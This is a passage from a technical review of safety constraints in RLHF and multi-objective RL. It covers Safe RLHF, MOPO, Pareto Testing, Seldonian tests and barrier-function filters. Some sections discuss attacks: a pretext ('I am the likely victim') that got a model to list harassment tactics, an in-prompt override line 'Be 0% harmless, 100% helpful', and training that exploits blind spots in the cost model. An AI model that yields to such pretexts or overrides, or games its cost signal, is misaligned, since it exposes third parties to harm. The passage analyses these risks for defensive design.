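Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's response to one from a comparison model $\mu$ on the main objective, and $q_k$ is the same probability for secondary objective $k$. The KL term penalises moving far from a reference model. For fixed multipliers $\lambda_k$, the solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with $(p + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k)/\tau$.

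This constrains harmfulness only relative to the comparison model. If the comparison model gives mostly harmful responses, a model can win 60% of the harmlessness comparisons and still be harmful most of the time.

The win rates come from limited data, so Agnihotri proposes to apply the constraint to a cautious estimate, which reweights the data in the least favourable way that stays within a set distance of the original. For example, suppose a model wins 90% of comparisons on one half of the data and 30% on the other. The plain average is 60%, but giving the worse half a weight of 0.7 lowers the estimate to 48%, below a required minimum of 55%.

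The published formula for the least favourable weights appears to have the wrong sign. The factor should be $e^{-z/\chi}$, where $z$ is the win rate being estimated and $\chi$ is a positive number, but the dissertation has $e^{z/\chi}$. With that factor, the better half gets a weight of 0.7 and the estimate is 72%, which is optimistic. The sign may be only a misprint, but if the code also uses it, the safeguard gives more weight to the better half instead of the worse one.

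A second problem is that MOPO's practical version doesn't keep the minimums fixed. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (May 2025) showed how to choose minimums that make the best solution Pareto optimal, but the procedure needs a sorted list of values from the Pareto front, which nobody has before training. The practical version therefore resets each minimum at regular intervals to a fraction of what a recent model achieved. Each reset permits a further loss, and the losses accumulate, as they do in C-MORL. With a fraction of 0.9, a model that wins 80% of harmlessness comparisons could drop to 47% after five resets.

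Agnihotri tested the method on three objectives using the model Zephyr-7b-beta. In the table, PARM is a single model conditioned on preference weights. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
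| MOPO, with multipliers | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO had the best helpfulness and humour of the three multi-objective methods, but PARM was less harmful. In another test, Agnihotri constrained response length, and the mean length was within the required range in every case. Individual responses could still fall outside that range, and for harm it is the individual responses that matter.

MOPO and Safe RLHF each train one model for one set of limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. Two later works prove results for versions of Safe RLHF that need no reward model. One of them, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), proves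 that its algorithms converge to the best solution, at a rate that depends on the number of training steps, the length of the conversations and the number of questions people are asked.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that methods of this kind also run slightly altered policies to collect feedback, and these might be harmful even if the main policy is not. It claims that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training meets the harmlessness constraints. This is the same kind of guarantee as CSTRL's, and it also applies to limits fixed in advance. None of these works offers a single model that can be set to a new limit with a proof that the limit will hold.

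### Errors in the score and rare prompts

Even a perfectly enforced limit would apply only to the cost model's score. Safe RLHF's final cost models correctly classified about 86% of test responses as harmful or harmless. Suppose this accuracy holds for harmful and harmless responses alike, and a language model gives 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The cost model would then miss about 7 of the harmful responses and wrongly flag about 133 of the 950 harmless ones.

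Training can make this worse, because it searches for responses with good scores, including harmful ones that the cost model misses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a stand-in for a goal can break the connection between the two. It cites a formal result from 2022 that optimising a stand-in can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. The cost model may therefore be less accurate on the responses that training produces than it was when tested before training.

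The average also depends on the test prompts. Safe RLHF's rate of 2.45% was measured on a mix of prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, public prompts, and a tenth of the prompts used in deliberate attacks. The same model would probably have had a higher rate if the mix had included more attacks.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that always gets a harmful response. The trick adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average rate of harmful responses, and a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. But someone who knows the trick can get a harmful response every time. A limit on the average rate therefore protects against harm that occurs by chance, but not against an attacker who chooses the prompt. A hospital can test a setting on a sample of prompts before deployment, but the result holds only for prompts like those in the sample.

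### A formal limit on helping without harming

A model that could tell attackers from other users might not have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which the model can't tell. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to tell someone how to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when the person claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for. An attacker could get the same list by making that claim.

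They model the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. The attacker can solve every problem that the defender can, as well as any system of linear equations. Under these assumptions, they prove that the following can't all be true:

1. The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
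2. In at least one game, the attacker can't compute his best strategy.
3. The advice is public, so both players receive it and can understand it.

For example, suppose a hospital can guard either its pharmacy or its records office each night. It loses 2 if the pharmacy is attacked while unguarded, 4 if the records office is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if the attacked place is guarded. The AI advises guarding the pharmacy on one night in three, at random, which makes the expected loss 4/3 wherever the attacker goes. From this advice, the attacker can work out his own strategy. He attacks the pharmacy with the probability $q$ that makes the hospital's two options equally bad, so $4(1-q) = 2q$ and $q = 2/3$. He could solve a game this small without the advice, but in a large game, finding a strategy from scratch may be much harder than solving the equations that the advice leads to.

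The proof uses this step for almost all games, leaving out only those with certain exact ties. Researchers generally believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time are harder, in a precise sense, than systems of linear equations. If that is false, the attacker could find his strategy without advice, and the result would not matter. Mattsson and colleagues also give a version for a security game with a similar gap between easy problems and NP-hard ones.

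"Harm" in this theorem means that the attacker can compute his best strategy, not that he does more damage. If the hospital follows the advice, he causes an expected loss of 4/3 whether he attacks the pharmacy, the records office or a mixture of the two. His strategy helps him only against a defender who doesn't follow the advice. The theorem therefore doesn't measure how much harm a helpful model must cause, and Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the trade-off is harder to assess in this model.

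They examine the size in a second model, where the AI knows a fact that the players don't. In one game, an attacker and a defender each search one of two places for a treasure, and they split it if both or neither find it. Each gets half on average. The defender would get three quarters if only she knew the place, but public advice leaves her with half. In another game, the defender gets half if the AI reveals everything, but three quarters if it reveals only the facts that favour her. Careful public advice can therefore sometimes help her at the attacker's expense.

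An AI meant to help can also make things worse, but only in games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss. In one example, the AI always announces when the defender is strong, to discourage an attack. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and attacks with full force. The defender's average result falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

### Who may change the setting

A weight on harmlessness changes the response for both attackers and defenders. Giving different people different settings breaks the third condition of the theorem, because the advice then depends on who receives it. Mattsson and colleagues mention screening users in advance, as AI companies already do for some of their most capable models, and asking questions that an honest user could answer more easily than an attacker. They warn that an attacker may invent experiences or behave well for several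 rounds if the advice is valuable enough.

Where the setting is stored affects who can change it. With rewarded soups and Panacea, the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are outside the conversation, so the company running the model can prevent users from changing them. MAESTRO takes them from ordinary text at the start of the prompt. Unless the company adds that line and the model ignores later imitations, a user could write "Be 0% harmless, 100% helpful" before a dangerous request. Lee and colleagues train the model on the full range of weights, including this setting, where it gets no reward for refusing.

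A company could fix the weight on harmlessness at 0.5 and let users divide the rest between helpfulness and humour. Users couldn't lower the harmlessness weight, but the amount of harm could still change with the other two. The company would need a separate limit on harm that holds for every permitted combination of weights, like the one in CoMOGA.

If the company publishes the model's parameters, it can no longer control the setting. Dai and colleagues recognised a similar risk when they released their data, which someone could use to train a model with the objectives reversed. An attacker with a published model that covers every balance wouldn't need to do that training.

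## Choosing a policy from the front and checking it before deployment

After training, the hospital has either a set of stored policies or a conditioned network, with an estimate of what each policy achieves. Someone still has to look at the trade-offs, set a limit, choose a policy or an input setting for the network, and test it before using it with patients.

### Setting the limit before or after seeing the front

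Research on multi-objective optimisation classifies methods by when a person states their preferences. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) distinguishes a priori methods, where the person states preferences before the search, from a posteriori methods, where they do so after a representative set of Pareto-optimal solutions has been computed. In interactive methods, the person guides the search while exploring solutions. The paper favours interactive methods on the grounds that any preference a person states is partial and perhaps flawed.

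The main argument for choosing afterwards is that people find it hard to state preferences before seeing any solutions. Reymond and colleagues add that a person who chooses from a front knows the consequences of each choice in advance. If an expert instead turns the person's wishes into a single score, the expert may get it wrong, and the person never sees the alternatives. The hospital that set its limit at 9 and got B without seeing A was in this position.

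The same example also supports fixing the limit first. Suppose the hospital set the limit at nine because its doctors considered ten close passes dangerous. Once the managers see that A cleans six more rooms than B, they have an incentive to call ten acceptable, although the danger to patients has not changed.

The hospital loses nothing by looking at the front before it sets a limit on electricity use. For a limit on injuries, the people who gain from loosening it shouldn't be the only ones to decide. The return can still be a legitimate reason to change that limit, since clean rooms prevent infections. The doctors could set the limit before anyone sees the returns and show the managers only the policies below it. Any later change would then need the doctors' approval.

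### What people look at when they choose

According to *TREX* (2026), people typically choose a policy by its returns, and few methods explain the choices. Returns can hide differences that matter for safety. For example, two policies may each clean 4 rooms with 5 close passes, but one passes close to visitors in a corridor and the other to patients who have just had surgery. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore summarise a set of policies by their behaviour as well as their returns.

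*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) explains a policy by comparing it with selected Pareto-optimal alternatives. For the hospital, the explanation might be that B cleans six fewer rooms than A but avoids five close passes. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) simulates each policy many times and shows policymakers the range of likely costs. Seeing the range would distinguish B, which makes 5 close passes on every shift, from the half-and-half mixture of A and C, which makes either 0 or 10.

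*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such tools and lists ethics among the emerging research directions. There is much less evidence about how people choose. In a bachelor's thesis on managing the Nile, Tezcan (2024) asked users to compare the clarity and usefulness of several visualisations, but a clear chart doesn't necessarily lead to a good choice. To test whether people loosen a limit when they can see the returns, researchers could show one group only the costs and another both costs and returns, then compare the limits they set.

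### Selection error

The costs on a measured front are estimated from a limited number of episodes, so choosing the policy that looks best favours policies whose costs were underestimated. Suppose the hospital has 20 policies that each average 5.2 close passes per shift, so none meets the limit of 5. It measures each average with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.3, which is about what 100 shifts per policy would give if close passes per shift had a standard deviation of 3.

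Each policy has a 25% chance of appearing to meet the limit. The probability that at least one does is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.3}\right)^{20} \approx 1 - 0.7475^{20} \approx 0.997,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On average, five policies appear safe, and the lowest measured cost is about 4.64. The measurements are unbiased, but the hospital has picked the policy with the luckiest one. Having more policies to choose from makes this worse, so a method that fills the front densely also creates more chances for an unsafe policy to look safe.

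Short tests also make this worse. With only five episodes per policy, as in Lin and colleagues' safety experiments, and the same variation between shifts, the error would have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 0.3.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe the same problem for any setting that people tune after training a model. In one experiment, the task was to compress data while keeping enough relevant information. Choosing the setting by its measured results alone violated that requirement in about 27% of 100 trials, compared with 7% for a method that tested the requirement statistically.

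### Testing with fresh episodes

The remedy is to choose a policy with one set of episodes and measure it again with new ones. The new average is unbiased because nobody used it to make the choice, but it still contains some error, so the hospital needs a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. If the cost of an episode is always between 0 and $M$, and the $n$ test episodes are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

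$$V_c(\pi) \le \hat V_c(\pi) + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat V_c(\pi)$ is the measured average. For costs between 0 and 10, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.39. A policy therefore passes a limit of 5 if its new average is at most 4.61.

If the hospital tests several policies and then chooses among those that pass, it has to divide the 5% chance of error among all the policies it tests. For 20 policies, each test gets 0.25%.

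| Policies tested together | Margin | Highest average that passes | Total test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 4.61 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 4.45 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 4.38 | 100,000 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of policies, but the total number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of policies. Reducing the margin for a single policy to 0.1 would take about 15,000 episodes. The margin also reduces return. On the line between C and A, each additional close pass corresponds to 0.8 more rooms, so a margin of 0.39 reduces return by about 0.3 rooms per shift.

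Testing 20 policies together lets a hospital change its limit later without retraining or retesting. With 95% confidence, all 20 bounds hold at once, whatever the limit is. If the hospital lowers its limit to 4, it can pick any tested policy with an average of at most 3.45.

Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of costs within the range. Student's t-test, which uses the measured variation, would give a margin of only 0.16 for a standard deviation of 3. But it assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when accidents are rare. For example, the limit in COX-Q's driving tests allowed one crash in 1,000 episodes. A car that crashes twice as often has a 55% chance of completing 300 test episodes without a crash. The measured average and variation are then both zero, so the t-test adds no margin and the car passes.

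When a limit applies to each episode, the hospital can count breaches. If the probability of a breach is $p$, the probability of seeing none in 300 episodes is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. No breaches in 300 episodes therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After $n$ episodes without a breach, the upper bound at the same confidence is about $3/n$, so the hospital would need about 30,000 shifts without a breach to show that breaches occur in fewer than one in 10,000 shifts.

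A 95% test passes at most 5% of unsafe policies. The chance that a policy is safe after passing also depends on how many unsafe policies people submit, so it is not necessarily 95%. If people test 100 unsafe policies and 5 safe ones separately, about 5 unsafe ones may pass, and then at least half of those that pass could be unsafe.

### Pareto Testing

A hospital can test many policies without dividing the 5% between them if it tests them in an order set beforehand. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) splits the data into two parts. The hospital uses the first part to estimate the front and rank its policies from most to least likely to meet the limits. It uses the second part to test them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Every policy that passed is certified.

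Pareto Testing stops at the first policy that fails, so it can certify a policy that truly exceeds the limit only if the first such policy in the order passes. The probability of that is at most 5%. The ranking has to come from separate data, because otherwise a lucky measurement could move a policy up the order and also help it pass.

For example, suppose the hospital ranks its 20 policies and then runs 1,000 fresh shifts with each one it tests.

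| Position | Close passes in the fresh test | Rooms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.5 | certified |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | certified |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.3 | certified |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.6 | certified |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | fails, so testing stops |
| 6 to 20 | | | not tested |

The hospital can deploy the fourth policy, which cleans 5.6 rooms. If it had tested all 20 policies together, only those with averages up to 4.45 would have passed, and the best certified policy would have cleaned 5.3 rooms. But when policies are tested in order, one unlucky failure near the top leaves all the later ones uncertified, even if they are safe.

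With several limits, a policy has to pass a test for each one. Each test can use the full 5%, because an unsafe policy breaks at least one limit and would have to pass the test for that limit too.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to speed up a language model by skipping parts of its computation. They chose among 6,480 combinations of settings to reduce computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. On five text classification tasks, Pareto Testing chose the settings that needed the least computation among the methods with a guarantee. Over 100 random splits of the data for one task, choosing by measured accuracy broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10%, while Pareto Testing stayed within that 10%. The experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, but the test only needs independent measurements within a known range, which test episodes can provide.

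Any random mixture of certified settings also provably meets the limits. A hospital that accepts mixtures can even include a policy nobody has tested, such as A. If C makes no close passes in 1,000 test shifts, its true average is at most 0.39 per shift with 95% confidence. A can't make more than 10 in a shift, so using A on 47% of shifts and C on the rest averages at most 4.9 close passes per shift, with the same confidence. CSTRL's random choice between a new policy and a known safe one relies on the same arithmetic.

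### Branching and early stopping

Reliability Graph-Based Pareto Testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone introduced in 2025, replaces the single testing order with a branching one. A failure rules out only the settings below it on the graph, so testing can continue on other branches. In one experiment, the goal was to find the shortest of 100 prompts that let a language model judge film reviews with an error of at most 20%. The method consistently found shorter prompts than Pareto Testing.

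However, its guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary Pareto Testing, which limits the probability of certifying even one unsafe setting. This method limits only the expected share of unsafe settings among those it certifies, for example to 10%. If it certified 20 policies and 2 were unsafe, a hospital that picked the one with the highest return might well pick an unsafe one, because less safe policies often have higher returns.

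Another extension, Adaptive Learn-Then-Test (2024), reduces the number of test episodes. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that each test of a robot can wear out hardware and put people at risk, so it is wasteful to keep testing a policy once its safety is clear. But an ordinary statistical test is no longer valid if someone checks the result after every episode and stops as soon as the policy passes. Adaptive Learn-Then-Test instead uses a running score that remains valid whenever the test stops.

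The score works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the policy's average cost is above the limit. With a limit of 5 and costs $c_t$ between 0 and 10, one simple version is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + b\,(5 - c_t)\big), \qquad 0 \le b \le 0.2.$$

If the true average is above 5, the gambler loses money on average, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore certify the policy as soon as the score reaches 20. With $b = 0.1$, a policy that makes exactly 4 close passes on every shift multiplies the score by 1.1 per shift, so the hospital can certify it after 32 shifts. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150. The advantage is smaller for policies whose number of close passes varies more between shifts. When 20 policies are tested together, each score has to reach 400, which takes the same policy 63 shifts.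 The method also lets the hospital give more test episodes to the policies that look most promising.

### Seldonian algorithms

Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, include the test in the training procedure. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), users can directly specify a requirement such as a probability of harm of at most 5%, instead of adjusting penalty weights until the behaviour looks right. If $D$ is the data and $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns, the guarantee has the form

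$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a limit on average cost, $g$ is the policy's expected cost minus the limit. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) suggests that $g$ could also penalise the expected number of collisions or the disagreement between agents.

The algorithm divides the data, trains a candidate on one part and tests it on the other. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy, and a person has to decide what to do next, such as keeping the old system. The algorithm tests only one candidate, so the test doesn't need to account for choosing among many. But that no longer holds if the hospital keeps training new candidates until one passes. Even with fresh test data each time, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe candidates passes a test at 95% confidence can be as high as 64%.

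*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this approach to language models with a method called HC-RLHF. The method keeps Safe RLHF's limit on the average harm score, but during training it adds a multiple of the score's standard deviation to the average. The candidate therefore has to stay well within the limit, which makes it more likely to pass the final test. That test uses Student's t-test, so the proof assumes that the average is normally distributed. According to the paper, Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the scores are bounded.

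In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, but they used resampled versions of the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject an unsafe one.

A second experiment lowered the limit on the harm score step by step. HC-RLHF met all five limits, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. The paper acknowledges that one trial per limit is too few to estimate a failure rate. The published algorithm compares the test scores with 0 rather than the chosen limit. As written, it would accept a model with an average score of −5 when the limit is −12. This may be a misprint, but anyone reusing the algorithm would need to correct it.

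A Seldonian algorithm certifies one policy for one set of limits, so it doesn't let a person choose from a front afterwards. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that the algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy that somebody else trained. A hospital that buys a finished robot could still run the same safety test, but if the robot failed, the hospital could only reject it or ask the manufacturer to change it.

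### Changed conditions, omitted harms and untested settings

All these tests assume that the test episodes resemble the ones after deployment. Suppose a policy makes 9 close passes on a busy shift and 3 on a quiet one. If it is tested in summer, when one shift in five is busy, the average is 4.2 and the policy passes the test. If half of the shifts are busy in winter, the average rises to 6, and more testing in summer wouldn't have revealed this. HC-RLHF has an equivalent problem when the prompts change. Harmful requests that were rare during training may become common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

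The hospital can protect itself against changes it foresees by setting a separate limit for each condition. The policy would have failed if busy shifts had their own limit of 5. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues similarly limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst class of text. Separate limits only work for conditions that the hospital thinks of and can reproduce in a test.

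A test also can't detect harms that the cost leaves out. A robot that rarely comes close to patients may still wake them at night or block an emergency exit. Farzaneh and Simeone measured this problem in a wireless network with limits on the delay for two groups of users. When they tested only the first group's limit, the chosen setting broke the second group's limit in 83% of runs, and when they tested only the second, it broke the first in 87%. Pareto Testing controlled both, but only because it was set up to test both. Choosing the policy with the highest return can make the problem worse, because a robot may clean more rooms by doing harm that the cost leaves out.

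Testing a conditioned network covers only the input settings that the hospital tried. A network that passes with a requested limit of 5 may fail at 6, and it isn't guaranteed to be safer at 4. Weights have the same problem, as the robot's sudden switch between C and A showed. The hospital can avoid this by offering staff a fixed menu of tested settings. Staff can then still change the trade-off without retraining, but they can't enter an arbitrary number.

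### Run-time safety filters

A run-time safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can also protect against untested settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several mechanisms of this kind, including shields, action masks and control barrier functions. A control barrier function $h$ assigns a number to each state $q$, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe a filter that replaces the policy's proposed action $v^{\text{policy}}$ with the nearest action that meets a condition:

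$$v^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_v \lVert v - v^{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(q') \ge \rho\, h(q).$$

Here $q'$ is the state that a model predicts after action $v$, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from patients, so $h$ is the distance minus 1, and $\rho$ is 0.8. At 3 metres, $h$ is 2 and can fall no lower than 1.6 in the next step, so the robot can move 0.4 metres closer. If the policy proposes moving a full metre closer, the filter shortens the step to 0.4 metres. At 1.5 metres, the robot can move only 0.1 metres closer. Unlike a limit on the average, the filter keeps the robot at least 1 metre away at every step, whatever the policy proposes, provided the predictions are right.

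The filter depends on someone choosing the right function $h$, the robot measuring its position correctly, and the model predicting what happens next. For example, if the robot moves from 1.5 to 1.4 metres from the patient, and the patient unexpectedly steps half a metre towards it, they are only 0.9 metres apart. The filter also needs at least one permitted action, and there may be none if two patients approach from opposite sides. A filter based on distance can't enforce a limit of 5 close passes per shift unless the state also includes the number of passes so far.

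Filtering can also reduce the return, for example if a robot keeps heading for a bed while the filter keeps stopping it. Yang, Werner and colleagues note that a policy trained without knowledge of the filter may behave too conservatively once the filter is on, and that solving the optimisation problem at every step can take a lot of computation. When filtering reduces the return, a front measured without the filter is no longer accurate, so the hospital should measure and test each policy with the filter on.

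CBF-RL tries to avoid these drawbacks by using the filter only during simulated training. It also changes the reward so that the policy learns to propose actions that need no correction. In real-world tests, a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The paper's theorem shows that filtered motion stays safe up to an error that shrinks as the time step gets shorter. The theorem does not cover the policy without the filter, so the unfiltered policy needs its own test on new episodes.
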